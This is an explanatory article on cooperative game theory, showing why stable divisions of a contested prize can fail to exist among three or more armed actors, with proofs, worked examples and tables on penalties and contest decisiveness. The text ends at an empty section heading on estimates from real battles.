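# Empty cores when three or more armed actors contest a single prize

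## What the core is, and how two armed rivals differ from three

In game theory, the core of a contest is the set of divisions of the prize that no group of contestants could improve on by acting together. If no such division exists, the core is empty. The simplest case in the study of war has three equally strong powers contesting a single prize, where any two can defeat the third at little cost. Jackson and Morelli (2009) use this case in *The Reasons for Wars*, a survey of formal theories of war, to show that bargaining can fail among three states even where two would face no obstacle to a deal.

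In a simple example, actors 1, 2 and 3 settle on a third of the prize each, and any pair that fights and wins would lose 6% of the prize to the war. Actors 1 and 2 hold 67% between them under the settlement, but by fighting together they could have 94%, or 47% each. They might use that threat to extract a new settlement that gives them 48% each and leaves actor 3 with 4%. Actors 2 and 3 would then hold only 52% between them, and they too could take 94% by fighting together, with, say, 60% going to actor 2 and 34% to actor 3. Actor 1 would then get nothing, so it would gain by offering actor 3 more than 34%. Jackson and Morelli conclude that no bargain is stable here, since under any split some pair holds at most two-thirds of the prize and could take 94% by fighting.

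The economist Francis Edgeworth introduced the underlying idea in 1881 to analyze trade, and Donald Gillies defined the core in game-theoretic terms in 1959.

### Coalition value and blocking

An armed actor is a state, a faction or an AI system that can seize part of the prize by force. The prize is whatever the actors contest, and for convenience its total value is set to 1. A division lists what each actor gets, which can be a share, a payment from another actor, or a chance of winning a lottery. A coalition is any group of actors who act together. By convention, a single actor and the group of all actors both count as coalitions.

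The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is what S can secure for its members by its own action, minus what they lose by fighting. The survey *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) uses the standard formal definition of a game as a pair (N, v), where N is the set of players and v assigns a number to every coalition within N.

A coalition's value depends on what "secure" means. Actor 3, fighting alone, gets nothing if the other two unite but might do rather well if they fall out. By the usual convention, v counts only what a coalition can be sure of. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a comparison of game theory with reinforcement learning (the training of software agents by reward), describes v similarly, as a binding agreement about what a coalition can guarantee. On that reading, each actor alone has a value of 0 in the opening example, each pair has 0.94, and all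 three together have 1 because nobody fights. The convention is cautious, and it fits war less well because an army's success depends so heavily on whether its enemies cooperate. Debraj Ray, an economist at New York University, calls this function "fundamental to game theory" in his lecture notes and warns of its limits in the same passage.

A coalition blocks a division if it can give every one of its members more than the division does. When members can share their takings freely, a single comparison settles the matter. Write xᵢ for the share of actor i, and x(S) for the sum of the shares of everyone in S. Then S blocks the division x exactly when

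v(S) > x(S),

because the excess can go round all the members. The core is the set of divisions that pass this test against every coalition:

x(N) = 1, and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The equal split among three powers fails because two of them could get 0.94 by force, more than the 0.67 they receive together under the split. Fairness is not part of the test, so a division that gives one actor nearly everything is in the core if no coalition could do better by force. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* puts it, the core concerns "what each agent could insist on", rather than what each has contributed.

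### Two rivals always have something to agree on

Fearon (1995) made the two-actor core familiar in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, though he did not use the word "core". He asked why rational leaders would ever fight when both sides know beforehand that war will bring them losses. Whatever the outcome, both would have done better to agree on it in advance and avoid those losses.

Suppose that actor 1 wins a war with probability p and actor 2 with probability 1 − p, and that the winner takes the whole prize. War costs them c₁ and c₂, both greater than zero and measured in the same units as the prize. If the actors care only about averages, war is worth p − c₁ to actor 1 and 1 − p − c₂ to actor 2. Now let x be the share that a peaceful settlement gives to actor 1. Actor 1 prefers the settlement to war if x > p − c₁. Actor 2, who receives 1 − x, prefers it if 1 − x > 1 − p − c₂, which rearranges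 to x < p + c₂. Both therefore prefer any settlement in which

p − c₁ < x < p + c₂.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is c₁ + c₂, the total cost of the war that the two would avoid, so it can never vanish while fighting costs anything at all. (Shares cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, so a range that would run past either limit stops there.)

Fearon's interval, with its end points added, is the core of the two-actor game. The game has only three coalitions: actor 1 alone, who can secure v₁ = p − c₁; actor 2 alone, who can secure v₂ = 1 − p − c₂; and the two together, who have the whole prize. In his course notes on game theory, Modica writes the core of such a game as v₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 − v₂. Substituting the two war values gives p − c₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ p + c₂. The core includes the end points because an actor who is indifferent between settlement and war has no reason to block.

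Fearon illustrates the result with two players who must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player. A split of $25 and $75 fails because the player with $25 would rather fight, but any split that leaves both players with more than $30, such as $40 and $60, is in the core. If one side grows stronger, so that its chance of victory rises from 50% to 70%, the range of acceptable shares for that side moves from $30–$70 to $50–$90, which is still $40 wide. The core does not single out any split within that range, and the two may haggle for a long time.

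Fearon's result requires that both sides recognise a single true probability of victory, that their leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the rivals can divide the prize at any point. The bargaining range is even wider if leaders dislike risk. The same reasoning applies to bargaining in general. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, derive the same conclusion from the Coase theorem, the proposition in economics that rational parties who bargain freely and can pay each other without limit will settle on whatever leaves them the most to share. In their model, a rich country avoids war with a poor, aggressive one by working out what the poor country could expect from an attack and paying it just enough tribute to make attacking not worthwhile.

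The step from two players to three also matters outside the study of war. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) examines games in which several players steer a shared system from state to state and each receives its long-run average payoff. The core is never empty with one or two players, but the paper constructs a three-player game whose core is empty. It also finds that the core is never empty, for any number of players, in games where each player instead has a goal stated in formal logic.

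### Indivisible prizes, and why dividing them is not enough

Two rivals may have no bargain that both prefer to fighting if the prize cannot be divided. If an issue allows only two outcomes, such as one prince or another on a throne, both may lie outside the bargaining range. In the $100 example, an all-or-nothing rule would allow only the splits $100–$0 and $0–$100, and the loser under either would rather fight. Some scholars take indivisibility seriously as a cause of war. In *Multiple Threats to Peace*, Ray (2010) calls it "eminently sensible" to hold that no payment can compensate for losing on some issues, and asks what payment a Muslim might accept for the conversion of India into a Hindu state.

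Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains much. Most disputes between states have many dimensions, and one state can compensate another with money. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba to avoid a war with Spain. Where an issue has only two outcomes, the parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars among themselves by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. A coin toss for the $100 is worth $50 to each player, while a war with the same odds is worth $30. Fearon admits that nobody in 1870 would have suggested that two candidates for the Spanish throne reign in alternate years, but he attributes this to custom and domestic politics rather than to the nature of thrones. Jackson and Morelli, following the political scientist Robert Powell, add that a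 lottery may fail because the loser cannot commit to accepting the result.

This is a good reply when there are two rivals, but it does not carry over to three. The three powers in the opening example could already divide the prize in any proportion. Replacing shares with lottery tickets would not help them, since a pair can block a division of chances just as it can block a division of land.

Ray shows the same difficulty inside a single society. He rules out the usual causes of war by assuming that everyone is fully informed and that society can commit to any transfers. In any one possible conflict between some group and everybody else, the gains that the two sides expect from fighting add up to less than the whole prize, so some transfer leaves both better off, as in Fearon's argument. But people can divide by class, region, religion or ethnicity, and the transfers that prevent one of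 these conflicts may not prevent the next. Ray finds that often no single allocation can meet all the threats at once.

Under Ray's formulas, if the cost of effort rises with its square and fighting destroys none of the prize, a group with a tenth of the population has a one in four chance of beating the other nine-tenths, because victory is worth so much per head that its members fight unusually hard. After subtracting the cost of that effort, the group expects about 16% of the prize. Ten such groups would together want about 156% of it to stay at peace. But if the winners spend the prize on something that every member of their group enjoys in full, however many they are, small groups lose this extra incentive to fight. Ray proves that a peaceful allocation then always exists, provided that any set of people can organise as a group and that money can compensate the others.

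In Ray's model, groups fight one at a time against the rest of society, and he points out that the model does not yield a value v(S) for each coalition. The model is closely related to the empty core but is not an instance of it. Ray identifies what the two have in common when he writes that Coasean optimism about bargaining often relies on there being just two warring parties, or a larger number who cannot form subgroups.

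Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, goes further and calls the guaranteed bargain an artifact of studying states in pairs. But his three states dispute where to set a policy, and he takes the opposite view from Ray on which kind of prize is more dangerous. The core in the opening example is empty because a pair can pool its strength and share the takings, whereas in the main version of Gallop's game each state fights alone. His result therefore supports the general doubt about two-party reasoning more than it supports the claim about divisible prizes.

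It can also be unclear how many actors a conflict has. Jackson and Morelli argue that the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians looks bilateral but is multilateral, because each side consists of many constituencies with different aims, and some of them may be able to wreck an agreement that the others would accept.

### An empty core is not a war

The core is empty when, for every possible division, some coalition could do better. This definition doesn't specify the order of moves, who talks to whom or who strikes first, so predicting war requires further assumptions. Jackson and Morelli write that full information, divisible outcomes and enforceable bargains do "not preclude war" among three or more countries, and that what happens will depend on the bargaining process and the coalitions' relative power. Ray is less consistent. He proves that no allocation is immune to a group that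 would gain by fighting. At one point he says that a certain number of small groups is enough to "make conflict inevitable", but this also requires that a group with something to gain will attack. By the end of the paper, he says he is not claiming that conflicts over private goods must always break out.

An unsafe division may not lead to bloodshed. The threat of a joint attack may be enough to make the weaker party give up its share. The actors may renegotiate for years. Or a profitable coalition may never form, because each partner doubts that the other will share the spoils once the common enemy is gone.

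The core can also be empty when no one is armed. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) models countries that divide the gains from a set of mutually consistent agreements. Unless some country is indispensable to reaching the target, some group of countries can block any given division of the gains. The worst possible outcome is a worse treaty or none. In reinforcement learning, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* applies the same test to how agents trained together share credit for a joint result. A division of credit is stable if no subgroup would rather train on its own.

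A non-empty core does not guarantee peace either. Two rivals have one whenever war is costly, yet they sometimes fight. This can happen, Fearon argues, because they conceal their strength or resolve from each other, or because they cannot commit to a bargain that both would like. If each of the two players dividing $100 feels certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war and will accept no less, although at the true odds any split between $30 and $70 would leave both better off than fighting.

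## The proof that a majority contest has no stable division

Suppose that any two of three actors can take the whole prize from the third, and that fighting costs nothing. Each pair then has a value of 1, and each actor alone has a value of 0. A division in the core would have to give every pair at least 1:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Each share appears in two of these conditions, so adding the three conditions gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3. The shares must therefore sum to at least 3/2, but the prize is worth only 1, so the core is empty. Lecture slides from the University of Leipzig, *The Core*, set out the proof in this form.

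The proof covers every division, but it does not identify which pair would overturn a given one. A cycle of three divisions illustrates how pairs can overturn them. The cycle starts at (2/3, 1/3, 0), where actor 3 has nothing.

- Actors 2 and 3 join forces and impose (0, 2/3, 1/3). Each of them gains 1/3, and actor 1 loses everything.
- Actors 1 and 3 impose (1/3, 0, 2/3). Each of them gains 1/3, and actor 2 loses everything.
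- Actors 1 and 2 impose (2/3, 1/3, 0). Each of them gains 1/3, actor 3 loses everything, and the three are back where they began.

At each step of the cycle, the junior partner in the ruling pair deserts to the actor who has nothing. The sum of the three conditions proves that the core is empty. The cycle alone would not prove this, because some games have both a core and cycles outside it.

There is still no stable division if war destroys a modest part of the prize. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (Wolansky 2015) uses a version of the standard empty-core example in which each pair gets 3/4 instead of 1, as if a war destroyed a quarter of the prize. The three pairs' conditions then add up to 9/4 and count each actor's share twice, so the shares must sum to at least 9/8, which is more than the whole prize of 1.

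### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 independently found a test for whether a core exists, given any number of actors and any coalition values. The test generalises the step of adding up the three conditions.

Imagine that each actor has one unit of time and divides it among the coalitions it belongs to. Coalition S meets for a fraction λ_S of the time, and all its members must attend. A collection of coalitions is balanced if some choice of positive fractions uses up every actor's time exactly. The three pairs form a balanced collection, with a weight of 1/2 on each, because every actor belongs to two of them. Any split of the actors into separate camps is also balanced, with a weight of 1 on each camp. The theorem is that the core is non-empty if and only if

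Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every balanced collection and its weights. Put loosely, part-time coalitions must not be able to produce more than everyone together.

One direction of the proof starts from a division x in the core. Every coalition gets at least its value under x, so Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ Σ λ_S x(S). On the right-hand side, each actor's share appears once for every coalition it belongs to, with weights that add up to 1, so the total is the sum of all the shares, which is v(N).

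The other direction uses linear programming, as *Cores of 3-distant convex games* (Bando, Hirai and colleagues, 2026) explains. Finding the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition is a minimisation problem. Its dual is to find the largest value of Σ λ_S v(S) over all balanced weights, and the two answers are always equal. If no balanced collection gives a sum above v(N), the prize is therefore large enough to satisfy every coalition.

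In the majority contest, a weight of 1/2 on each pair gives 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2, which is more than 1. By the dual, the smallest prize that would satisfy every pair is 3/2, with each actor getting 1/2 of the original prize.

For three actors who never lose by joining forces, the whole theorem reduces to one inequality:

v(12) + v(13) + v(23) ≤ 2v(N).

The other balanced collections split the actors into separate camps, and their conditions always hold if joining forces never loses value. Larger contests are harder to check because they have many more minimal balanced collections, those that contain no smaller balanced collection. *On the closest balanced game* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues, 2026) lists 6 for three actors, 42 for four, 1,292 for five and 132,422,036 for seven.

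A single collection of coalitions is often enough to show that a core is empty. In one such collection, each of the n coalitions leaves out a different actor and has a weight of 1/(n − 1). If all of them can win the prize, the weighted sum of their values is n/(n − 1), which is more than the prize's value of 1. Bando and colleagues study a class of games in which passing this check also guarantees a nonempty core. They restate the check in terms of each actor's contribution, meaning the value the actor adds by joining the rest. The contributions must sum to at least the value of the whole. In a majority contest, the rest can win without any given actor, so every contribution is zero and the core is empty.

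### Costless contests for a fixed prize

The majority contest belongs to a much wider class of contests with empty cores. Suppose that fighting destroys nothing and that the prize always goes to one side or the other. Whatever a coalition S can secure, everyone outside it loses, so

v(S) + v(N∖S) = 1 for every S,

where N∖S stands for all the actors who are not in S. The coalition values might be certainties, as in the majority contest, or chances of victory.

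Suppose such a contest has a division x in its core. Then, for every coalition S, x(S) ≥ v(S) and x(N∖S) ≥ v(N∖S). The left-hand sides add up to 1, and so do the right-hand sides, so both inequalities must be equalities. Each actor therefore gets exactly what it could secure alone, and each coalition's value is the sum of its members' values. If the values do not add up in this way, the core is empty.

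With two actors, the core is never empty. The only possible fight is 1 against 2, so v(1) + v(2) = 1 by assumption, and a division that gives each actor its value is stable. In Fearon's model, the bargaining range shrinks to the single point p when war costs nothing, but it does not disappear.

With three actors, a core also requires v(1) + v(2) + v(3) = 1, which the set-up does not guarantee. Suppose that each of three equal actors has a 20% chance when it fights the other two. Each pair then expects 80% of the prize, and satisfying all the pairs would take 120% of it. If a lone actor instead has a 40% chance, perhaps because allies coordinate badly, each pair would settle for 60%, but each actor alone would want 40%, and the total is again 120%. The core is therefore empty whether a pair's chance is greater or less than the sum of its members' separate chances. For equal actors, a core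 exists only when each has a chance of exactly one in three, and it contains only the equal split.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded this branch of game theory in 1944, called a game "inessential" if every coalition's value is the sum of its members' individual values. They chose the name because nobody in such a game has a reason to form a coalition. A costless contest for a fixed prize has a core only if it is inessential.

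### How large a penalty restores a core

Penalties for breaking a settlement create slack, and game theorists use the ε-core to measure how much slack a contest needs for a stable division. The ε-core subtracts the same amount, ε, from the value of every coalition smaller than the whole. Garcia-Segador and colleagues describe the least core as the ε-core with the smallest ε that allows a stable division. In a contest between armed actors, ε represents any penalty for breaking a settlement, such as destruction or retaliation.

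Suppose that any m of n equal actors can take the whole prize, and that m is more than half of n, so that two separate coalitions can't both win. With a penalty of ε, a winning coalition can secure 1 − ε. Consider all the coalitions of exactly m actors. Each actor belongs to a fraction m/n of them, so under any division the average holding of such a coalition is m/n. At least one coalition holds no more than the average, and it will accept the division only if 1 − ε ≤ m/n. The penalty must therefore be at least

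ε = 1 − m/n.

The equal split achieves this minimum, because every coalition of m actors then holds exactly m/n. If m is less than n, no other division achieves it, because every coalition of m would have to hold the same amount, which requires equal shares.

| Actors needed to win | Penalty that restores a core | Equal share | Share per winner after a costless seizure | Gain per winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
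| 2 of 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 3 of 5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 51 of 101 | 50/101, or about 0.495 | 1/101 | 1/51 | 98% |
| 9 of 10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/9 | 11% |

For bare majorities, the required penalty rises towards half the prize as the number of actors grows. A bare majority of a large group can nearly double its members' shares by dispossessing the rest, whereas nine actors who dispossess a single other actor gain little. The 6% loss in the opening example of three powers is far below the third of the prize that a core would require, and it would be too small even in a contest where nine of ten actors had to agree.

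The penalty applies to the coalition as a whole. In the three-actor contest, if the two partners equally share a loss of 1/3 of the prize, each loses 1/6, which cancels the gain from moving from 1/3 to 1/2.

A uniform penalty can reduce some coalitions' values more than necessary when others have more to gain by breaking away. Garcia-Segador and colleagues allow a different reduction for each coalition and choose the reductions with the smallest sum of squares. In their example, four companies can earn 100 together, but companies 1, 2 and 3 could earn 95 without company 4, companies 2, 3 and 4 could earn 88 without company 1, and the core is empty. The method reduces the values of only seven of the fourteen smaller coalitions, none by much more than 10. Only one division is then stable, and it gives the companies about 22, 33, 30 and 15. For three equal actors under majority rule, the method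 reduces each pair's value by 1/3, as the uniform penalty does.

### Veto actors

The core is also non-empty if one actor is indispensable. A contest is winner-take-all if every coalition is worth either 0 or 1 and adding members never makes a winning coalition lose. A veto actor is one who belongs to every winning coalition. The core of a winner-take-all contest is non-empty exactly when there is at least one veto actor, and every division in the core gives nothing to actors without a veto.

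If an actor i has no veto, the others can win without i, so a stable division must give them the whole prize and leave i with zero. If nobody has a veto, everyone must get zero, which is impossible because the whole prize has to be divided. If some actors have vetoes, any division of the whole prize among them is stable, because a coalition that leaves out any of them cannot win and a coalition that includes them all already has the whole prize.

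Course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, also titled *The Core*, give the example of a parliament with $100 million to allocate. Parties A, B, C and D have 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats. Under simple majority rule, A can win with any one partner, and the other three can win without A, so no party has a veto and the core is empty. If the rules require 80% of the votes, no coalition can win without both A and B, and any division of the money between the two is in the core. C and D get nothing, even though A and B need one of them, because if either asks for a payment, A and B can turn to the other.

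The core does not determine how several veto actors share the prize. The nucleolus is a rule that selects one division by making the worst-treated coalition's complaint as small as possible, then the next worst, and so on. *Computing the Least-core and Nucleolus for Threshold Cardinality Matching Games* (2014) shows that this rule divides the prize equally among the veto actors. In *Links Are Not Enough*, when patient countries bargain over the gains from consistent trade agreements, the indispensable countries likewise split the surplus equally and the rest get nothing. Indispensability there has little to do with size. In data on 80 economies, the network can become nearly as consistent without Germany or France as with them, but not without Ukraine or Costa Rica.

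Such lopsided divisions are stable in a single contest, but repeating the contest can make more equal ones stable too. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) considers three players who repeatedly divide a dollar, where player 1 has a veto but needs a partner. They can sustain equal thirds with the rule that any departure returns them permanently to the core division. That rule doesn't deter player 1, who gets everything in the core division, but it does deter potential partners, who would gain a larger share today and lose a third of a dollar in every later round. If player 1 can make secret side payments to each of the others, they can no longer sustain equal thirds, and player 1 takes the whole dollar every time.

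A majority contest can have a core even when no actor holds a veto, if the actors are unreliable. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (2012) defines a coalition's value as its expected winnings when each member turns up only with some probability. Suppose that each of three actors turns up with probability p. A pair wins only if both members turn up, so its expected share of the prize is p². A coalition of all three wins if at least two turn up, so its expected share is 3p² − 2p³. The Bondareva–Shapley condition for a core is then (3/2)p² ≤ 3p² − 2p³, which holds when p is 3/4 or less. In that range, the third actor adds enough as a reserve that the three can divide the prize so that no pair would gain by excluding the other actor.

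### An indivisible prize

Fearon's answer to indivisible prizes was that two rivals can always draw lots. With three actors, lots have the opposite effect.

Suppose the prize is a throne that must go whole to one actor, and the actors cannot use lotteries or payments. Only three outcomes are possible. If actor 3 holds the throne, actors 1 and 2 are strong enough to seize it, but only one of them can take it and the other still gets nothing. A coalition blocks an outcome only if every member gains, so this pair does not block. No actor can win alone either, so all three outcomes are in the core. With two evenly matched rivals, by contrast, the loser could fight alone.

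The result depends on the requirement that every conspirator must strictly gain. If a coalition will instead act whenever at least one member gains and none loses, actor 2 is willing to help actor 1 to the throne for no reward. The two actors who do not hold the prize can then overturn any outcome, so the core is empty again. For a divisible prize, the choice between these definitions makes no difference, because a member who gains can always give a small share to a partner who does not. For an indivisible prize, the choice determines whether the core is empty, though in practice small details can decide whether the unrewarded partner joins. If helping leaves that partner even slightly worse off, the partner will not join under either definition. A slight grudge against the reigning actor is enough to make the partner join.

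A lottery removes the ambiguity, because actors 1 and 2 can agree to seize the throne and toss a coin for it, which raises each one's chance of winning from zero to one half. The argument for a divisible prize then applies unchanged to chances of winning. A fair three-way draw gives any pair a combined chance of 2/3, but the pair could raise that to 1 by seizing the throne. The same cycle also occurs, with (2/3, 1/3, 0) now read as chances. None of this depends on the actors' attitudes to risk, because an actor who can only win or lose always prefers a larger chance of winning.

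The outcome is still unstable after the coin toss, because the losing conspirator and actor 3 both have nothing and would each gain from a second plot with a second coin toss. A payment from the new holder to the accomplice works the same way as a lottery, since both conspirators gain.

### The stable set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern studied majority games before anyone had defined the core in these terms. They proposed a different kind of solution, a set of divisions that could be stable as a whole even if no single division was stable on its own.

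One division blocks another if some coalition can secure its part of the first by its own action and every member gets strictly more than under the second. In a stable set, no division blocks another, and every division outside the set is blocked by one inside it. *What is a VNM stable set, really?* (Nisan, 2021) restates this definition.

For the three-actor majority contest, the classic stable set contains three divisions, one for each pair of actors. The two members of the pair get 1/2 each, and the remaining actor gets nothing.

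None of these divisions blocks another, because a move between any two of them benefits only one actor, who cannot win alone. Any division outside the set gives at least two actors less than 1/2. Otherwise two actors would hold at least 1/2 each, which would use up the whole prize and put the division inside the set. The two actors with less than 1/2 can combine and take half each, so a division in the set blocks the one outside. The same argument works when any three of five equal actors can win, with each member of the winning trio taking a third.

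Because the core is empty, some majority can still do better than each division in the set. From (1/2, 1/2, 0), for example, actor 3 can offer actor 2 a better deal at (0, 3/4, 1/4). But actors 1 and 3 would both gain from replacing that with (1/2, 0, 1/2), which would leave actor 2 with nothing. Actor 2 therefore has a reason to refuse the offer if it looks two moves ahead.

Nisan uses this kind of foresight to explain stable sets. Suppose the actors agree on which outcomes are plausible, and they rule out an outcome if and only if some coalition could move from it to a plausible one that its members prefer. The sets of plausible outcomes that fit this rule are exactly the stable sets. On this reading, the classic set means that everyone expects some pair to rule and share equally, and nobody trusts an offer of more than half.

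Many other expectations are just as consistent. Fix actor 3's share at any number c below 1/2 and let actors 1 and 2 divide the remaining 1 − c in every possible way. This is also a stable set:

- Within the set, actor 3 always gets c, so it never gains from a move, and actors 1 and 2 can't both gain from redividing a fixed sum.
- If a division gives actor 3 more than c, actors 1 and 2 hold less than 1 − c between them, and both can gain by cutting actor 3 back to c.
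- If a division gives actor 3 less than c, actor 3 can join whichever of the other two has less. That actor holds at most 1/2, which is below 1 − c, so both can gain by moving back into the set.

The third actor in such a set receives a customary allowance c, which can be any number from 0 up to, but not including, 1/2. Any of the three could be in that position. The theory therefore limits what a consistent social convention can look like, but it does not predict which convention will arise or who will be left out. The equal three-way split belongs to such a set only when c is 1/3, and it is not in the classic set.

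A game can also lack a stable set, as the mathematician William Lucas showed in 1967 with a ten-player example. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* shows that some games with 14 or more players have neither a stable set nor a core. Even simple majority games took decades to explore. *An undiscovered von Neumann-Morgenstern solution for the (5,3) majority rule game* (1977) reported a new stable set for the contest in which three of five players can win. All these results take each coalition's strength as fixed, whereas in war an actor that gains part of the prize may become stronger.

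### How play moves outside the core

Explicit bargaining rules can lead to the same half-and-half division as the classic stable set. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games* (Moldovanu 1992) describes a game in which one player proposes a coalition and a division to another, who can accept or make a counterproposal. Once all its members agree, the coalition forms and the game ends, which is why the deal lasts. If the core is empty, only a pair forms, and its members receive what Moldovanu calls their "outside options". These are demands, one for each player, set so that any two add up to exactly what that pair can obtain. In the majority contest, each actor therefore demands 1/2. The three demands sum to 3/2, the same figure as in the Bondareva–Shapley test, so all three actors cannot agree.

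*Attraction of the Core and the Cohesion Flow* (Laplace Mermoud, 2025) studies a process without proposals or a final round. Each coalition that holds less than its value pushes for a larger share, and pushes harder when its shortfall is larger. The division moves continuously in the direction of the combined push. If the core is not empty, the division approaches it from any starting point and never cycles. The proof uses a measure of total dissatisfaction, half the sum of the squared shortfalls. The division always moves in the direction that reduces dissatisfaction fastest, so dissatisfaction keeps falling until it reaches zero, which happens only in the core.

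Laplace Mermoud leaves the case of an empty core open, but the majority contest is simple enough to work out. A pair's shortfall is 1 minus what its two members hold, which is exactly the third actor's share. Combining the three pushes gives

dxᵢ/dt = 1/3 − xᵢ.

Every actor's share drifts towards 1/3. From (2/3, 1/3, 0), actor 1's share shrinks and actor 3's grows, while actor 2's stays the same. At the equal split, each pair is still 1/3 short of the whole prize, but the three pairs' pushes cancel out. The equal split is also the division that the smallest uniform penalty would make stable.

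In the cycle at the start of this section, which had the same actors and coalition values, the pairs acted one at a time, and each imposed a new division before the next could respond. When all the pairs press their claims at once and no pair can act alone, the contest settles at equal shares, although every pair would still gain by breaking away.

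## Contests in which the stronger side only has better odds

In the majority contest, any two of three equal actors always beat the third, so a stable division requires a penalty of a third of the prize. Real wars are less predictable. If two allies only have better odds than their opponent, they gain less on average by attacking, and a smaller penalty can deter them.

The most common formula for such odds comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study lobbying. A side of strength a beats a side of strength d with probability

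a^α / (a^α + d^α).

The exponent α measures how decisive the contest is. If one side is twice as strong as the other, its odds are 2 to 1 at α = 1, 4 to 1 at α = 2 and 8 to 1 at α = 3. When α is close to zero, the contest is nearly a coin toss whatever the strengths, and as α grows, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) explain in *Technologies of Conflict* that the formula follows from a few general requirements, including that multiplying both armies by the same number leaves the odds unchanged.

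### The cost that makes a division stable

Two of three equal actors together have twice the strength of the third, so they win with probability 2^α/(2^α + 1). Let C be the joint cost that the two allies pay for fighting, win or lose, as a share of the prize. Under the equal split, any pair already holds 2/3, so it has no reason to attack if

C ≥ 2^α/(2^α + 1) − 2/3.

No other division works with a lower C, because under any division some pair holds 2/3 or less. When α is at least 1, a core therefore exists exactly when C reaches this threshold. The calculation assumes that actors care only about their average payoffs and that allies divide the prize as they agreed, although victors may well turn on each other.

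The table gives the threshold for several values of α. The figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from a published study. The last two columns show two alternatives to the cost. War might destroy part of the prize, so that even the winners get less, or the defender might have an advantage, such as fortifications, that multiplies its odds.

| α | Pair's chance of winning | Joint cost that restores a core | Or: share of the prize that war must destroy | Or: factor that must multiply the defender's odds |
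|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 0.072 | 0.098 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 80% | 2/15, or 0.133 | 1/6, or 0.167 | 2 |
| 3 | 89% | 2/9, or 0.222 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.303 | 0.313 | 16 |
| Very large | Nearly 100% | Nearly 1/3 | Nearly 1/3 | No limit |

A joint loss of 0.06, the same size as the loss in the opening example of three powers, would be enough for any α up to about 1.4.

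In Tullock's formula with α = 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, so allies gain nothing by fighting together. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) applies the same formula to three rivals in a ruling junta and describes α above 1 as economies of scale in fighting. *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas, 1998) found the same boundary in a model of three players and one prize, where two ally against the third if and only if fighting has increasing returns. The boundary also holds when the actors' strengths differ. A costless contest for a fixed prize has a nonempty core only if each coalition's chance of winning is the sum of its members' separate chances, and with three or more actors Tullock's formula meets that condition only at α = 1.

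A chance of stalemate helps deter an attack only if fighting is costly. If a stalemate leaves the old division in place, an attack is less likely to change anything, but the allies still gain on average when fighting has no cost. If half of all wars end in stalemate, half the cost in the table is enough to deter an attack.

Adding more equal actors barely changes the threshold. At α = 2, it is 0.133 for three actors and 0.15 for four, and it never goes much above 0.15 for any number of actors if every coalition bears the same joint penalty. In the majority contest, the required penalty rises from a third of the prize towards a half, but here a bare majority has little better than even odds and so gains little by attacking. At α = 2, the coalition with the most to gain contains about three-quarters of the actors.

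### Unequal strengths

The threshold is usually lower when strengths are unequal. Suppose three actors have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α = 2. The two strongest beat the weakest with probability 0.94, the strongest and the weakest beat the middle actor with probability 0.84, and the two weaker actors have even odds against the strongest. Before costs, the three pairs' values add up to about 2.286. A core exists only if their sum after costs is 2 or less, so each pair's joint cost must be at least 0.286/3, or about 0.095. The threshold for three equal actors is 0.133.

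At that cost, the only stable division gives the three actors about 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 of the prize. The strongest actor's share of the prize is larger than its share of the total strength. If the actors divided the prize in proportion to strength, two alliances would be profitable, both including the strongest actor, and the cost would have to be about 0.145 to deter them.

If one actor is stronger than the other two combined, greater decisiveness eventually makes peace easier. With strengths of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the threshold rises from 0 at α = 1 to about 0.07 at α = 2.5, then falls to about 0.04 at α = 5 and keeps falling towards 0. At very high α, no coalition can win without the strongest actor, which then has a veto.

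### Low decisiveness and attacks by single actors

Below α = 1, the threat comes from single actors instead of pairs. At α = 0.5, a pair of equal actors beats the third only 59% of the time, so it would rather keep its two-thirds of the prize. But a lone actor beats the other two 41% of the time, which is more than the third it holds under the equal split. All three actors would want 41%, so the core is empty unless fighting costs a lone attacker at least

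1/(2^α + 1) − 1/3.

This threshold is 0.081 at α = 0.5 and approaches 1/6 as α falls towards zero.

A lone actor has such good odds only if its two opponents fight as one army. Polborn and Polborn show that when α is below 1, the opponents would rather fight separately. In a three-way fight among equals, each actor wins a third of the time, so the attacker gains nothing.

In this model, the weakest of three unequal actors still prefers a three-way fight to peace, because peace gives each actor a share of the prize proportional to its strength and the model allows no side payments. With strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and α = 0.5, the weakest actor would win 26% of three-way fights but gets only 20% of the prize in peace. A division of 42%, 32% and 26% would match each actor's odds and remove this incentive to fight.

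### Estimates from real battles

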